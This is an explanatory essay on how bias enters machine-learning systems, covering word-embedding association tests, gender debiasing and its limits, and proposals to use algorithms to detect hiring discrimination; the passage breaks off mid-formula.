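# Whether AI exposes or reinforces society's biases, and how designers choose which biases a system carries

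## What bias in an AI system means and how it gets there

Bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system treats or depicts groups of people. It can enter through machine learning, which is a way of building software from examples. Developers collect records, such as past loan decisions, photographs or billions of sentences from the web, and let a program adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit the patterns in those records. The resulting model can then score new applicants, label new photographs or write new sentences. The records come from societies in which men and women, and people of different races, have had unequal chances, so the patterns that the model picks up include that inequality.

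Researchers agree that such differences exist but disagree about how the systems affect public knowledge of prejudice. Alice Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, takes the more hopeful view. In *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2024), she compares AI to a mirror and argues that people should ask what they can learn from the reflection rather than whether the human or the machine is fairer. On this view, a learned system lets people measure and then correct prejudice that is otherwise diffuse.

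Critics reply that most people encounter the output as a score, not as a reflection of society. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) reports that AI systems make bias harder to detect by presenting output as objective. In *The Problem with AI Discrimination*, the science writer Andrei Mihai writes that systems that learn from the results of their own decisions "launder bias through the language of objectivity". People can challenge an official who makes a prejudiced decision, but a prediction based on data looks neutral. The two positions are compatible, because a researcher with access to a model may find its bias easy to measure while a rejected applicant sees no sign of it.

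### Associations, errors and outcomes

People use the word "bias" for three findings. A stereotyped association is a link between a group and a trait. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests for such links with pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and records which one a language model rates as more probable. A difference in error rates means a system is wrong more often about one group, as when a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. A difference in outcomes means one group receives fewer loans, interviews or hospital places.

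These can occur separately. The smile detector may fail for women even if it contains no stereotypes. A language model full of stereotypes may be used for a task, such as correcting spelling, that doesn't affect who gets a place.

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in errors or outcomes, whatever its cause, and it may or may not be unfair. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) counts a systematic error as bias only if it comes with an unfair outcome. American employment law distinguishes disparity from unfairness. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its black employees. The Court ruled against the company because the diploma had little to do with job performance. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies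 and Goel, 2018) points out that the same disparity would have been legal if the job had needed the diploma.

Another reason for caution is that error rates can differ between groups even when a system treats equal risks equally. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true chance of default, accepts everyone at 10 per cent and refuses everyone at 40 per cent. In group A, 80 of 100 applicants are at 10 per cent and 20 are at 40. In group B the split is 50 and 50. Of the people who would have repaid, the lender refuses 12 out of 84 in group A (14 per cent) and 30 out of 75 in group B (40 per cent). The gap comes from the groups' different base rates of default, 16 per cent in A and 25 per cent in B. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this effect infra-marginality. They argue that equalising the error rates would usually require treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or some high-risk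 members of the other as low-risk.

Some lay people reason the same way. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) reports a study of 85 participants, who often accepted a difference between groups as legitimate once they could see how performance differed by group.

However, the lender's defence depends on how well it knows the risks. A real lender relies on records of default, which may reflect higher interest rates charged to group B in the past. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this point and warn that a wrongly recorded outcome can distort every score built on it. A disparity is therefore a reason to find out how the records came about.

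### From the records to the decision

In a 1996 article on computer systems in general, Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum classified bias by where it comes from. Friedman and colleagues summarise the three categories. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes that predate the technology, as when designers unknowingly write software that suits boys better than girls. Technical bias comes from solving a design problem, as when a computerised punch-card ballot needs long written directions, which put less educated voters at a disadvantage. Emergent bias appears only in use. For example, much American educational software rewarded competition, which could handicap pupils whose culture prizes cooperation.

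Machine learning makes pre-existing bias harder to separate from technical bias, because data can carry old attitudes into a system even when no designer shares them. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, therefore divide the process more finely, identifying six sources of harm between the first recording of data and the system's final use. They object to the phrase "biased data" because it covers too many different faults to suggest a remedy.

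A firm that wants software to screen applications for engineering jobs might license a language model, train it further on the firm's own files and have it score each applicant.

The files include only people who applied to the firm, so whoever gathered them has already decided whom the data covers. Such gaps are easy to overlook. In 2012 a Boston start-up launched StreetBump, an app that used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to detect potholes so that the city could send repair crews. Xiang recounts that the app undercounted potholes in poorer neighbourhoods, where fewer people had smartphones. Suresh and Guttag note that even with a perfectly representative sample, a model will tend to be less reliable for a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, because it has few examples of that group to learn from.

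Bias can also enter through what the files measure. If supervisors logged each engineer's mistakes but watched some engineers more closely, they would have logged more mistakes for those engineers. With enough data, random errors average out, but the effect of uneven supervision remains. Managers settled this part of the system, possibly years before anyone thought of training a model.

The firm must then choose a label, the recorded outcome that the system is to predict. It would like to predict who will be a good engineer, but its data doesn't record that. It does have past managers' ratings, which can serve as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for something else. Suresh and Guttag show why the choice of label matters with a story of two colleagues. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and it improves when she adds pictures of women. The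 other finds that his model rarely rates women as suitable for a job, and adding records of more women changes nothing. Her detector had lacked examples of women, while his model already had plenty, but the same human judges had rated all of them, so adding more only repeated their judgement. The project's leaders usually choose the label, and this choice can matter more than any later one, as it did when a hospital algorithm predicted cost in place of illness.

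### What training rewards

Developers also decide what counts as success in training, and that choice alone can strengthen a bias. Suppose 70 of 100 recorded engineers are men, and a system must guess an engineer's gender with no other information. It will answer "man" every time if it always gives the most likely answer, but only about 70 times in 100 if it draws its answers at random in proportion to the records.

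A developer who counts correct guesses will prefer the first system, even though it never answers "woman". Always answering "man" is right 70 times in 100, while sampling is right about 58 times (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

Language models usually work somewhere between the two. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favors the likelier word. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the share of men among the engineers stays at about 70%. At 0.5 it is about 84%, and at 0.2 about 99%. The data and the trained model are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from the choice of temperature, often made by a programmer at the firm that uses the model.

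No one yet knows what share of women in the training data would produce a given result in a model's output. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open problem. If developers want an image model to show women in a profession as often as labour statistics record them, matching the training data to those statistics is not enough, and no known training method reliably achieves that rate.

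### What post-training changes

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pre-training. Its developers then use examples and ratings to teach it how to behave, which is called post-training. The firm in the example has no say in either stage.

In a study published in November 2026, Yahia and colleagues tracked bias through pre-training and post-training, using more than 780 saved versions of small open models, mostly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in roughly the first 7 per cent of pre-training, while the model was still learning basic language skills. The preference was stronger where the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the model's training text. Most of the preference remained after post-training.

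The choice of training text mattered, but its effects would be hard to plan for. When the training data for one set of models left out the discussion site Reddit, gender scores moved closer to even on both tests, while race scores rose on one and fell on the other.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (October 2026), Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, another open model, for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. Compared with the version before post-training, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If half the workers in an occupation had been women before post-training, about 76 in 100 would be women after the third stage.

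Post-training changed the overall gender balance but kept the stereotype about who does which job, so secretaries were still much more likely than carpenters to be women. The researchers could not trace the shift to word counts, since the examples used in the first stage contained only 7.7 per cent more female than male words and mostly linked the 15 occupations with men. Some of the first jump may come from the method, because the earliest version could not follow instructions and needed a differently worded prompt. Both teams chose models whose makers publish the intermediate versions, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

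### Cut-offs, use and feedback

Someone has to turn the imagined system's scores into decisions by choosing a cut-off. If many women score between 50 and 60, lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 lets them in without any change to the model. People with different stakes will want different cut-offs. Suresh and Guttag give the example of predictive policing, where the police may care most about not missing anyone dangerous, while residents may care most about not being wrongly flagged.

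Once the system is deployed, its users decide how to apply it. Recruiters may treat a score as a final decision when its builders meant it for sorting applications, or managers may start using it to set pay, which nobody tested it for.

Using the system also produces new records. The firm never learns how the people it rejected would have worked out, so the next version trains on the people the last version let in. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data or the people that later systems are trained on. The Gender Equity Policy Institute describes the same process across the industry, where one model's biased output becomes training data for the next.

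### Why deleting a column does not delete the information

Removing race and gender from the files does not prevent bias when other columns carry the same information. If two postcodes have 100 applicants each, the first might have 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and the second the reverse. A system that has never seen a group label but rejects everyone from the first postcode will reject 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. This can happen without anyone intending it. If past managers rated group A lower, the postcode helps to predict those ratings, so using it improves the model's score in training. Free text contains more clues to group membership, such as a first name, a women's college or a year's gap in employment.

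Corbett-Davies and Goel connect the postcode case to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans based on neighbourhood. A bank could judge applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. Even if its risk estimates were correct on average for every neighbourhood, the bank could still deny loans to creditworthy members of a minority. They add that deleting a column of data can hurt the group it was meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Wisconsin has adopted gender-specific tools for that reason.

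Deletion also makes audits harder. An audit is a structured test of a system for differences between groups, and auditors need to know people's race to compare outcomes by race. Xiang notes that some countries refuse to collect such data at all.

### Reproduce, amplify, conceal, expose

A system can reproduce, amplify or conceal the bias in its training data. It reproduces a bias by showing it at about the same strength as the data does, such as 70 men among 100 engineers. It amplifies a bias by showing it more strongly, as the system that always answers "man" does. It conceals a bias by keeping it but removing the signs that would let people notice it. Biderman and colleagues see something like concealment in OpenAI's repair of DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". The company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests,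 which changed the pictures but not the model's associations. Whether that removed the bias depends on whether "bias" means an association or an outcome.

A system exposes a bias by making it measurable when it was previously unknown, denied or impossible to prove. The same system can also amplify the bias. The screening software might treat women worse than the managers did, but because an auditor can run it thousands of times, it might also provide the first firm evidence of how the managers had judged applicants.

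Analyzing such cases means asking what bias the data contained, how that bias reached the output, whether the system made it easier or harder to see, and which design decision determined the result.

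## Word embeddings: measuring stereotypes in ordinary text

A word embedding is a table that assigns each word a list of numbers, often 300 of them, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Each list, called a vector, gives the word's coordinates as a point in space. Developers built these tables so that search engines and document classifiers could compute which words are related. In 2016 and 2017, researchers showed that the distances between the points also reflect stereotypes about gender and race. Researchers could therefore use embeddings to measure prejudice in text, but embeddings could also introduce that prejudice into software.

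### How the vectors pick up associations

A program learns an embedding from plain text, without being given a dictionary or any separate information about men and women. In word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, a small neural network predicts each word from the words around it. After each prediction, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to make the right word more probable next time. GloVe, a 2014 method from Stanford, counts how often words occur near each other and fits the vectors to those counts.

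With either method, words that have similar neighbours get similar vectors. "Nurse" and "surgeon" do, for example, because both appear near "hospital" and "patient". But if "nurse" appears more often near "she", or near other words that often appear with "she", its vector also moves towards those of the female words. The training procedure treats this pattern the same way as the link between nurses and hospitals.

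Counting word pairs would be less reliable than using embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out that "male nurse" is several times as common as "female nurse", because writers often leave out what readers will assume. A count of these phrases would therefore associate nurses with men. In the Google News vectors that the team studied, "nurse" is still closer to the female words, since training draws on all of a word's neighbours. Counting would also wrongly record a male doctor in "he went to the doctor", an example from *Sexist textbooks*, a 2024 analysis of 1,255 books from 34 countries.

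### An association test for words

Psychologists measure unspoken associations in people with the Implicit Association Test. Participants sort words as fast as they can, and they are much quicker at pairing flowers with pleasant words than at pairing insects with pleasant words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan built a counterpart for word vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). Their preprint, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), gives the formulas and results in detail.

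The test uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates, and the bottom line is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

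A researcher then picks two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size d compares the two target sets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

As an example with invented two-dimensional vectors, suppose A contains only "he", at (1, 0), and B contains only "she", at (0, 1). X contains "engineer" and "mechanic", and Y contains "nurse" and "librarian".

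| Word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| mechanic | (12, 5) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| nurse | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| librarian | (5, 12) | 0.38 | 0.92 | −0.54 |

The average score is 0.37 for X and −0.37 for Y, a gap of 0.74. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.41, so d is about 1.8, out of a maximum of 2.

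To check whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher shuffles the target words between X and Y and recomputes the gap. Four words can be split into two labelled pairs in six ways, and only the original split gives a gap this large. A random shuffle would therefore match it one time in six, so the result is only weak evidence against chance. With eight words on each side there are 12,870 possible splits, so a strong result is much harder to attribute to chance.

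### What the test found in web text

Caliskan's team ran the test on GloVe vectors that the method's developers had already trained on 840 billion words of web text. The team took its word lists from the original psychological studies rather than choosing words that might favour its argument, though it had to drop some names that were too rare in the text. It found every human association it looked for.

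| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
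| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The two columns are on different scales. The human figures depend on how much people's reaction times vary, and the embedding figures depend on how much associations vary from word to word. An embedding score of 1.81 against a human score of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that the web is more sexist than the people who took the test.

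The researchers also used names from a hiring experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical apart from the name. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. In the vectors, the European American names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names were, with an effect size of 1.50. The text therefore contains an association in the same direction as the employers' behaviour, but this result can't show that the association caused the behaviour.

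The team then compared the vectors with official statistics. For 50 occupations, they measured how much closer each occupation's word was to female words than to male words. The correlation between this measure and the share of women in the occupation in 2015 was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with the share of women among people with each name was 0.84.

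The published abstract calls these patterns "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". The claim that they are recoverable is well supported, since the team got similar results from word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The size of the biases is less certain. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) recommends caution with the test because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that it systematically overestimates bias.

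The test also detects only the biases someone thinks to look for. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who never tests for caste and so misses a bias against certain Indian surnames. The paper presents an algorithm that generates the tests automatically from the vectors. When run on three public embeddings, it listed racial, gender, religious and age biases that mostly matched the stereotypes people reported.

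### A century of text against the census

An embedding depends on its training text, so embeddings trained on old text can be used to measure old attitudes. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues used nine sets of vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, learned from American historical texts and Google Books. They compared each occupation's average distance from female words with its average distance from male words, then checked the results against the US census.

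The first check used present-day Google News vectors, in which the share of women in an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in its gender association (r² = 0.499). The historical vectors were noisier, and in the weakest decade the share of women accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation. But a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in every decade, so scores could be compared across periods. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average association of occupations with men weakened as women took more of the jobs.

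The researchers used adjectives to study attitudes that censuses don't record. The adjectives associated with women changed most between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. From the 1960s, words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women, at a rate that would have made them gender-neutral soon after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change.

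The team used surnames to represent ethnic groups. In 1910 the adjectives closest to Asian surnames, relative to white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive", so one stereotype had replaced another. Surveys of Princeton students offered an independent check on the Chinese stereotypes. Changes between 1933 and 1969 in the traits students attributed to Chinese people accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in how the vectors changed.

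Word embeddings trained on historical text are the strongest early evidence that a learned system can expose bias. Nobody can now survey the Americans of 1910, and reading a century of books by hand would take too long and depend too much on the reader. The vectors also measure the size and timing of changes that historians had described in words.

The method works better for broad trends than for single words. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and outside the top hundred in 1990, yet in the Google News vectors it was more strongly associated with women than "emotional" was. Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into such rankings. Published books also reflect the people who could get published. The surname method couldn't measure stereotypes of Black Americans because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans.

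### The same vectors inside products

A historian wants word vectors to preserve the prejudices of the text, but a company that builds them into a search engine usually doesn't. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching a university directory for a computer science PhD student. Two students' pages are identical except for the names, John and Mary. Since computing terms are closer to male names, a search engine that used the vectors to rank pages would put John's higher. If employers then contacted the first names on the list, the software would amplify the field's gender imbalance. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a real example in Google Translate as it worked in 2016. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and the service translated the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" with "he" but used "she" for a nurse. Across 50 occupations, the gender association of the word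 vector almost perfectly predicted which pronoun appeared.

Bolukbasi's team found that word2vec vectors trained on Google News completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They proposed removing gender from the vectors.

The first step is to find a gender direction. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives an arrow from the male word to the female one, and subtracting "man" from "woman" gives a similar arrow. The team calculated the single direction, g, that best captured what ten such arrows had in common. How far a word lies along g measures its gender.

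The second step removes that component from words that should be neutral. If w is the word's vector, with length 1, the new vector is

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The top line subtracts the part of w that lies along g, and the bottom line restores the length to 1. In an invented three-dimensional example where the first coordinate is gender, "nurse" might be at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Neutralising them gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), so neither leans towards "she" any more.

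A third step makes the vectors for pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except for gender, so that "babysit" is equally close to both. This also removes a useful distinction, because "grandfather" can be a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and "grandmother" is not used that way.

To decide which words should keep their gender, the team searched for dictionary definitions that contained words like "female" or "husband", then went through the results by hand and kept 218 words that they considered gendered by definition. A classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the full set, and the rest were to become neutral. "Grandmother" keeps its gender because its definition specifies a woman, while "nurse" loses it although most nurses are women. Words like "beard" and "nursing" are harder to classify, because beards usually go with men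 but some women have them, and "nursing" can mean a profession or breastfeeding. The researchers call the choice subjective and recommend adapting it to each application.

By the researchers' own measures, the method worked. They had the computer generate 150 analogies to "she" and "he" and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each one. Before the change, 19 per cent of the analogies seemed stereotyped to at least half of the workers. Afterwards, 6 per cent did. The computer now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed, so the vectors remained useful.

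### What remained after the correction

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) asked whether neutralising had removed the gender information. In the invented example, "nurse" and "receptionist" had a similarity of 0.87 before neutralising and 0.80 after. They are still close neighbours, so anyone who knows that one is a stereotypically female job can guess that the other is too.

The same was true of the real vectors. The researchers took the 500 most female and 500 most male words by the original measure, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A standard algorithm then sorted the corrected vectors into two groups by closeness, without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender 92.5 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent before the correction and about 50 per cent for guesswork. In a second test, the researchers trained a classifier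 on 1,000 words, and it correctly predicted the original gender of 89 per cent of 4,000 others.

They also tested a method by Zhao and colleagues (2018), which gathers gender information into a single coordinate during training so that developers can discard it. The classifier recovered gender from the resulting vectors with 97 per cent accuracy.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They called it indirect bias and measured how much of the similarity between two words came from the gender direction. For "receptionist" and "softball" the share was 67 per cent, and after the correction "receptionist" was no longer among the words most closely tied to "softball". But they gave only examples, and Gonen and Goldberg showed that most of the grouping remained across the vocabulary.

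Some of that grouping may be harmless. The most female words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most male words included "teammates" and "training camp". Words about babies and words about sport would form separate groups even in a society without prejudice. The tests show that gender can be recovered from the embeddings, but not how much of the remaining association is stereotype.

For a company that screens applicants, though, recoverable gender is already a problem. Software trained on past hiring decisions could learn to prefer male-typed words in a CV and extend that preference to related words, without ever using "he" or "she". An auditor who checked only the gender direction would find nothing, because the correction sets that measure to zero. The correction therefore unintentionally hides much of the bias. The developers had used the same measure to define bias and to test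 whether they had removed it, and other researchers found the remaining bias only by measuring it differently.

### Newer measurements

Modern language models have largely replaced fixed word vectors in products, but social scientists still train the vectors because they take little computing power and each set reflects one known body of text. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) ran the association test on Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75, and found stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. That comparison depends on translations of American word lists, which may fit some languages better than others. *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings* (2025) applied the test and Bolukbasi's measure to occupations in Arabic media, and *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition*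 (2025) used historical vectors to study Japanese writing before and after the war.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Increasingly separate spheres?*, applied the method to *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper. They selected 125,532 articles from 1990 to 2023 that mentioned women or their roles, and trained separate word vectors for each year. They then measured how close words for women were to 17 terms for public and working life and to 17 terms for marriage, care and housework. Words for women moved away from the public terms from the late 1990s, and more strongly in the 2010s. The researchers had also expected the association with domestic terms to strengthen, but it stayed strong and fairly level.

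Official policy still supported equality between the sexes, so the embedding exposed something that formal statements did not. The result depends on the 34 terms, which the researchers chose after reading samples of the newspaper and consulting experts.

### Fact, prejudice or both

Given the high correlation with employment statistics, the word vectors may reflect facts about the labour market rather than prejudice. "Nurse" may be close to "she" because most nurses are women. Caliskan's team accept this point and call such associations veridical, meaning true to the facts. They add that the facts may themselves result from past injustice, so software that judges people by an accurate association can still do harm.

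The evidence suggests that embeddings reflect both the actual share of women in occupations and stereotypes about those occupations. In the vectors that Garg and colleagues made from historical text, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to male words in every decade. In the Google News vectors, crowd workers' ratings of occupational stereotypes explained 66 per cent of the variation in gender association, while the actual share of women explained 45 per cent. People also tended to overrate how female an occupation was when the vectors made it more female than the census would predict, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two sets of deviations.

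Age offers a cleaner test because a person's age is an objective fact. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found no systematic age difference between working men and women in the US census. Yet women were associated with youth in nine language models and in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, social roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age (r = 0.87). Researchers have since adapted association tests to current chatbots.

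Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger in their pictures than male ones, according to their published birth dates. Each picture is accurate, but the collection misrepresents working women because the people in it are not typical. A model trained on such material can therefore learn a false association from accurate data.

Whether to keep an association depends on the task. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compare two programs that use the same vectors. One analyses old job advertisements to infer whether men or women did the work, and needs the stereotypes to do this well. The other rates job applicants, and the same stereotypes would make it unfair. The researchers therefore prefer to leave the vectors alone and control how programs use them. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend the neutralised version as the default, since developers who reuse public vectors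 may never check which associations they contain. They also respond to the complaint that one should fix society instead of its word vectors, arguing that software relying on biased vectors can make society's bias worse.

Gonen and Goldberg's results weaken the case for relying on neutralised vectors, because a developer may wrongly assume that the bias is gone. But leaving the vectors unaltered works only if someone sets rules for the program's output and checks that it follows them. Narayanan favours this approach in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, arguing that developers should state which biases they consider acceptable instead of trying to sanitise the language.

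## The proposal to use algorithms to detect discrimination

Word embeddings can show that a body of text contains a stereotype, but a rejected job applicant who sues has to prove that a particular employer discriminated. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that this would be easier to prove if the employer had used an algorithm. They limit the claim to screening decisions, such as hiring, lending and college admissions, in which someone picks people from a pool by predicting how they will do.

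They start from the fact that human motives are hard to discover, even for the people who have them. An investigator with access to an algorithm, however, can change one feature of an applicant and rerun it. The algorithm's developers also had to choose its data and specify its objective, so they can keep a record of both. With that record, the investigator can trace a disparity to the choice that caused it, or find that the cause lies outside the decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, repeat the argument but accept that the way companies use algorithms today can increase the risk of discrimination.

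### Why discrimination by people is hard to prove

American law forbids disparate treatment, which in employment means treating someone worse because of race or sex. Some civil rights laws also forbid disparate impact, which occurs when a rule, such as Duke Power's diploma requirement, puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. A claim of disparate treatment usually depends on why the employer acted, and the employer may not know. In experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, yet they insisted that the others had made no difference. A manager who says she chose the applicants who seemed like "good workers" may also be unaware of what influenced her.

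Statistics about many decisions don't settle an individual case. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer presented evidence that Georgia used the death penalty more often when the offender was black and the victim white. The US Supreme Court rejected his challenge because he had not proved discrimination in his own case.

In *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, Mullainathan (2019), one of the economists, describes meeting this problem in his résumé experiment with Marianne Bertrand. The experiment took thousands of applications and gave only an indirect estimate of discrimination in the job market at large. He couldn't ask a recruiter what she would have done with Brendan's résumé if the name had been Jamal, because she might lie or not know. With an algorithm, a researcher can change the name and read the new score.

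### The trainer and the screener

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that what people call "the algorithm" is two programs. One, the screener, takes an applicant's details and returns a score. The other, the trainer, builds the screener from past records.

People decide which past cases the trainer uses, which outcome it predicts and which facts about each person it can use. The trainer then weights those facts by how well they predict the outcome. If left-handed police officers had performed as well as right-handed ones, it would give handedness no weight. The researchers therefore treat the screener as a mechanical result of earlier human choices, and look for discrimination in those choices.

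An auditor can test the screener by running it on thousands of real or invented applicants. To test the trainer, she can build her own screener from the firm's data and label. If hers predicts much better, the firm either did careless work or tampered with the training, perhaps by subtracting points from every woman's score. She can also give the trainer invented records in which black workers are more productive than white ones. If the new screener still strongly prefers white applicants, she has reason to suspect a hidden rule.

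Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a real estate company on trial for rejecting women. The women had more schooling than the men it hired, but the company says experience mattered more. If managers judged each applicant as a whole, it is hard to tell whether experience was the reason or an excuse they found later. If the company used an algorithm, expert witnesses could examine it. They might find that it treats otherwise similar men and women alike but predicts sales in the first year, a measure that favours men. They could then retrain it to predict sales over two years. If women then did as well as men and total sales hardly changed, the company would struggle to defend its original choice.

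### What it means to change only race

Changing an applicant's recorded race is simple when the data has a column for it, but the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu doubt that the result means much. Kohler-Hausmann criticised this kind of test in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), and the two extended the criticism to machine learning in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They argue that race and sex are social categories, made up partly of the circumstances that the test tries to hold fixed, so no one can describe the same applicant with only her race changed.

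Suppose a screening algorithm that doesn't take race as an input gives a black applicant 60 points. Changing her race in the firm's files leaves the score at 60. Moving her to a postcode in a mostly white district raises it to 68, and changing her high school as well raises it to 75. The effect of race is 0, 8 or 15 points, depending on which details the auditor counts as part of race. A computer can run all three tests, but someone has to decide which one is legally relevant.

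One reply is to include the history of the data in the comparison. The 2023 philosophy paper *How I Would have been Differently Treated* considers an imaginary risk-scoring program that produces more false alarms for one racial group. If racist policing skewed the program's data, then race did affect the prediction and the program may be discriminating wrongfully, but it is not if the same skew arose by chance. This approach still compares a person with how she would otherwise have fared, but the test is much harder to carry out because editing a column of data is no longer enough, and an auditor can't rerun years of policing.

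Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, measure whether similarly qualified members of different groups get different results, instead of trying to isolate the effect of race. The measure applies regardless of what the decision-maker intended or whether race was an explicit factor. In the example, an auditor would compare the applicant with white applicants who would do the job equally well. This method also works for human decisions, but it requires a trustworthy record of who is qualified.

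### Discrimination in technical choices

Even a complete record may not reveal discrimination to a court. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst describe how discrimination can enter through choices that look purely technical, such as how a firm defines a good employee or how much detail it collects about applicants. They expect most of this to be unintentional, but a prejudiced employer could also engage in what they call masking, making such choices on purpose and then pointing to an apparently neutral model. Even a plaintiff who finds the problem could lose, they add, because a court may accept any model that predicts a legitimate business outcome.

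Kleinberg and colleagues cite this work and agree that bias enters through such choices. In one of their examples, a firm collects rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not of two-year colleges. But they argue that these choices leave evidence. A court can compare the label the firm chose with other labels the firm had data for, and the firm's inputs with its competitors'. A firm may claim to value punctuality above all when years of its promotion records contradict that.

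The proposal addresses masking better than it addresses the legal problem. An algorithm can show what it would cost a firm to reduce a disparity, but the court must still decide how much of that cost the firm should bear. Kleinberg and colleagues ask whether a workforce that is 1 per cent more productive would justify hiring 10 per cent fewer people from minorities. They say the answer depends on values, which the calculation can't supply.

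### Attributing a disparity to its source

To show how an investigator could attribute a disparity, the researchers divide it into four parts. Write D for the average in the advantaged group minus the average in the disadvantaged group. Let f be people's true productivity, g the outcome that the developers chose to predict, h the ideal prediction of that outcome from the facts the model receives, and t the score that it actually gives after training. In slightly simplified notation:

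D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

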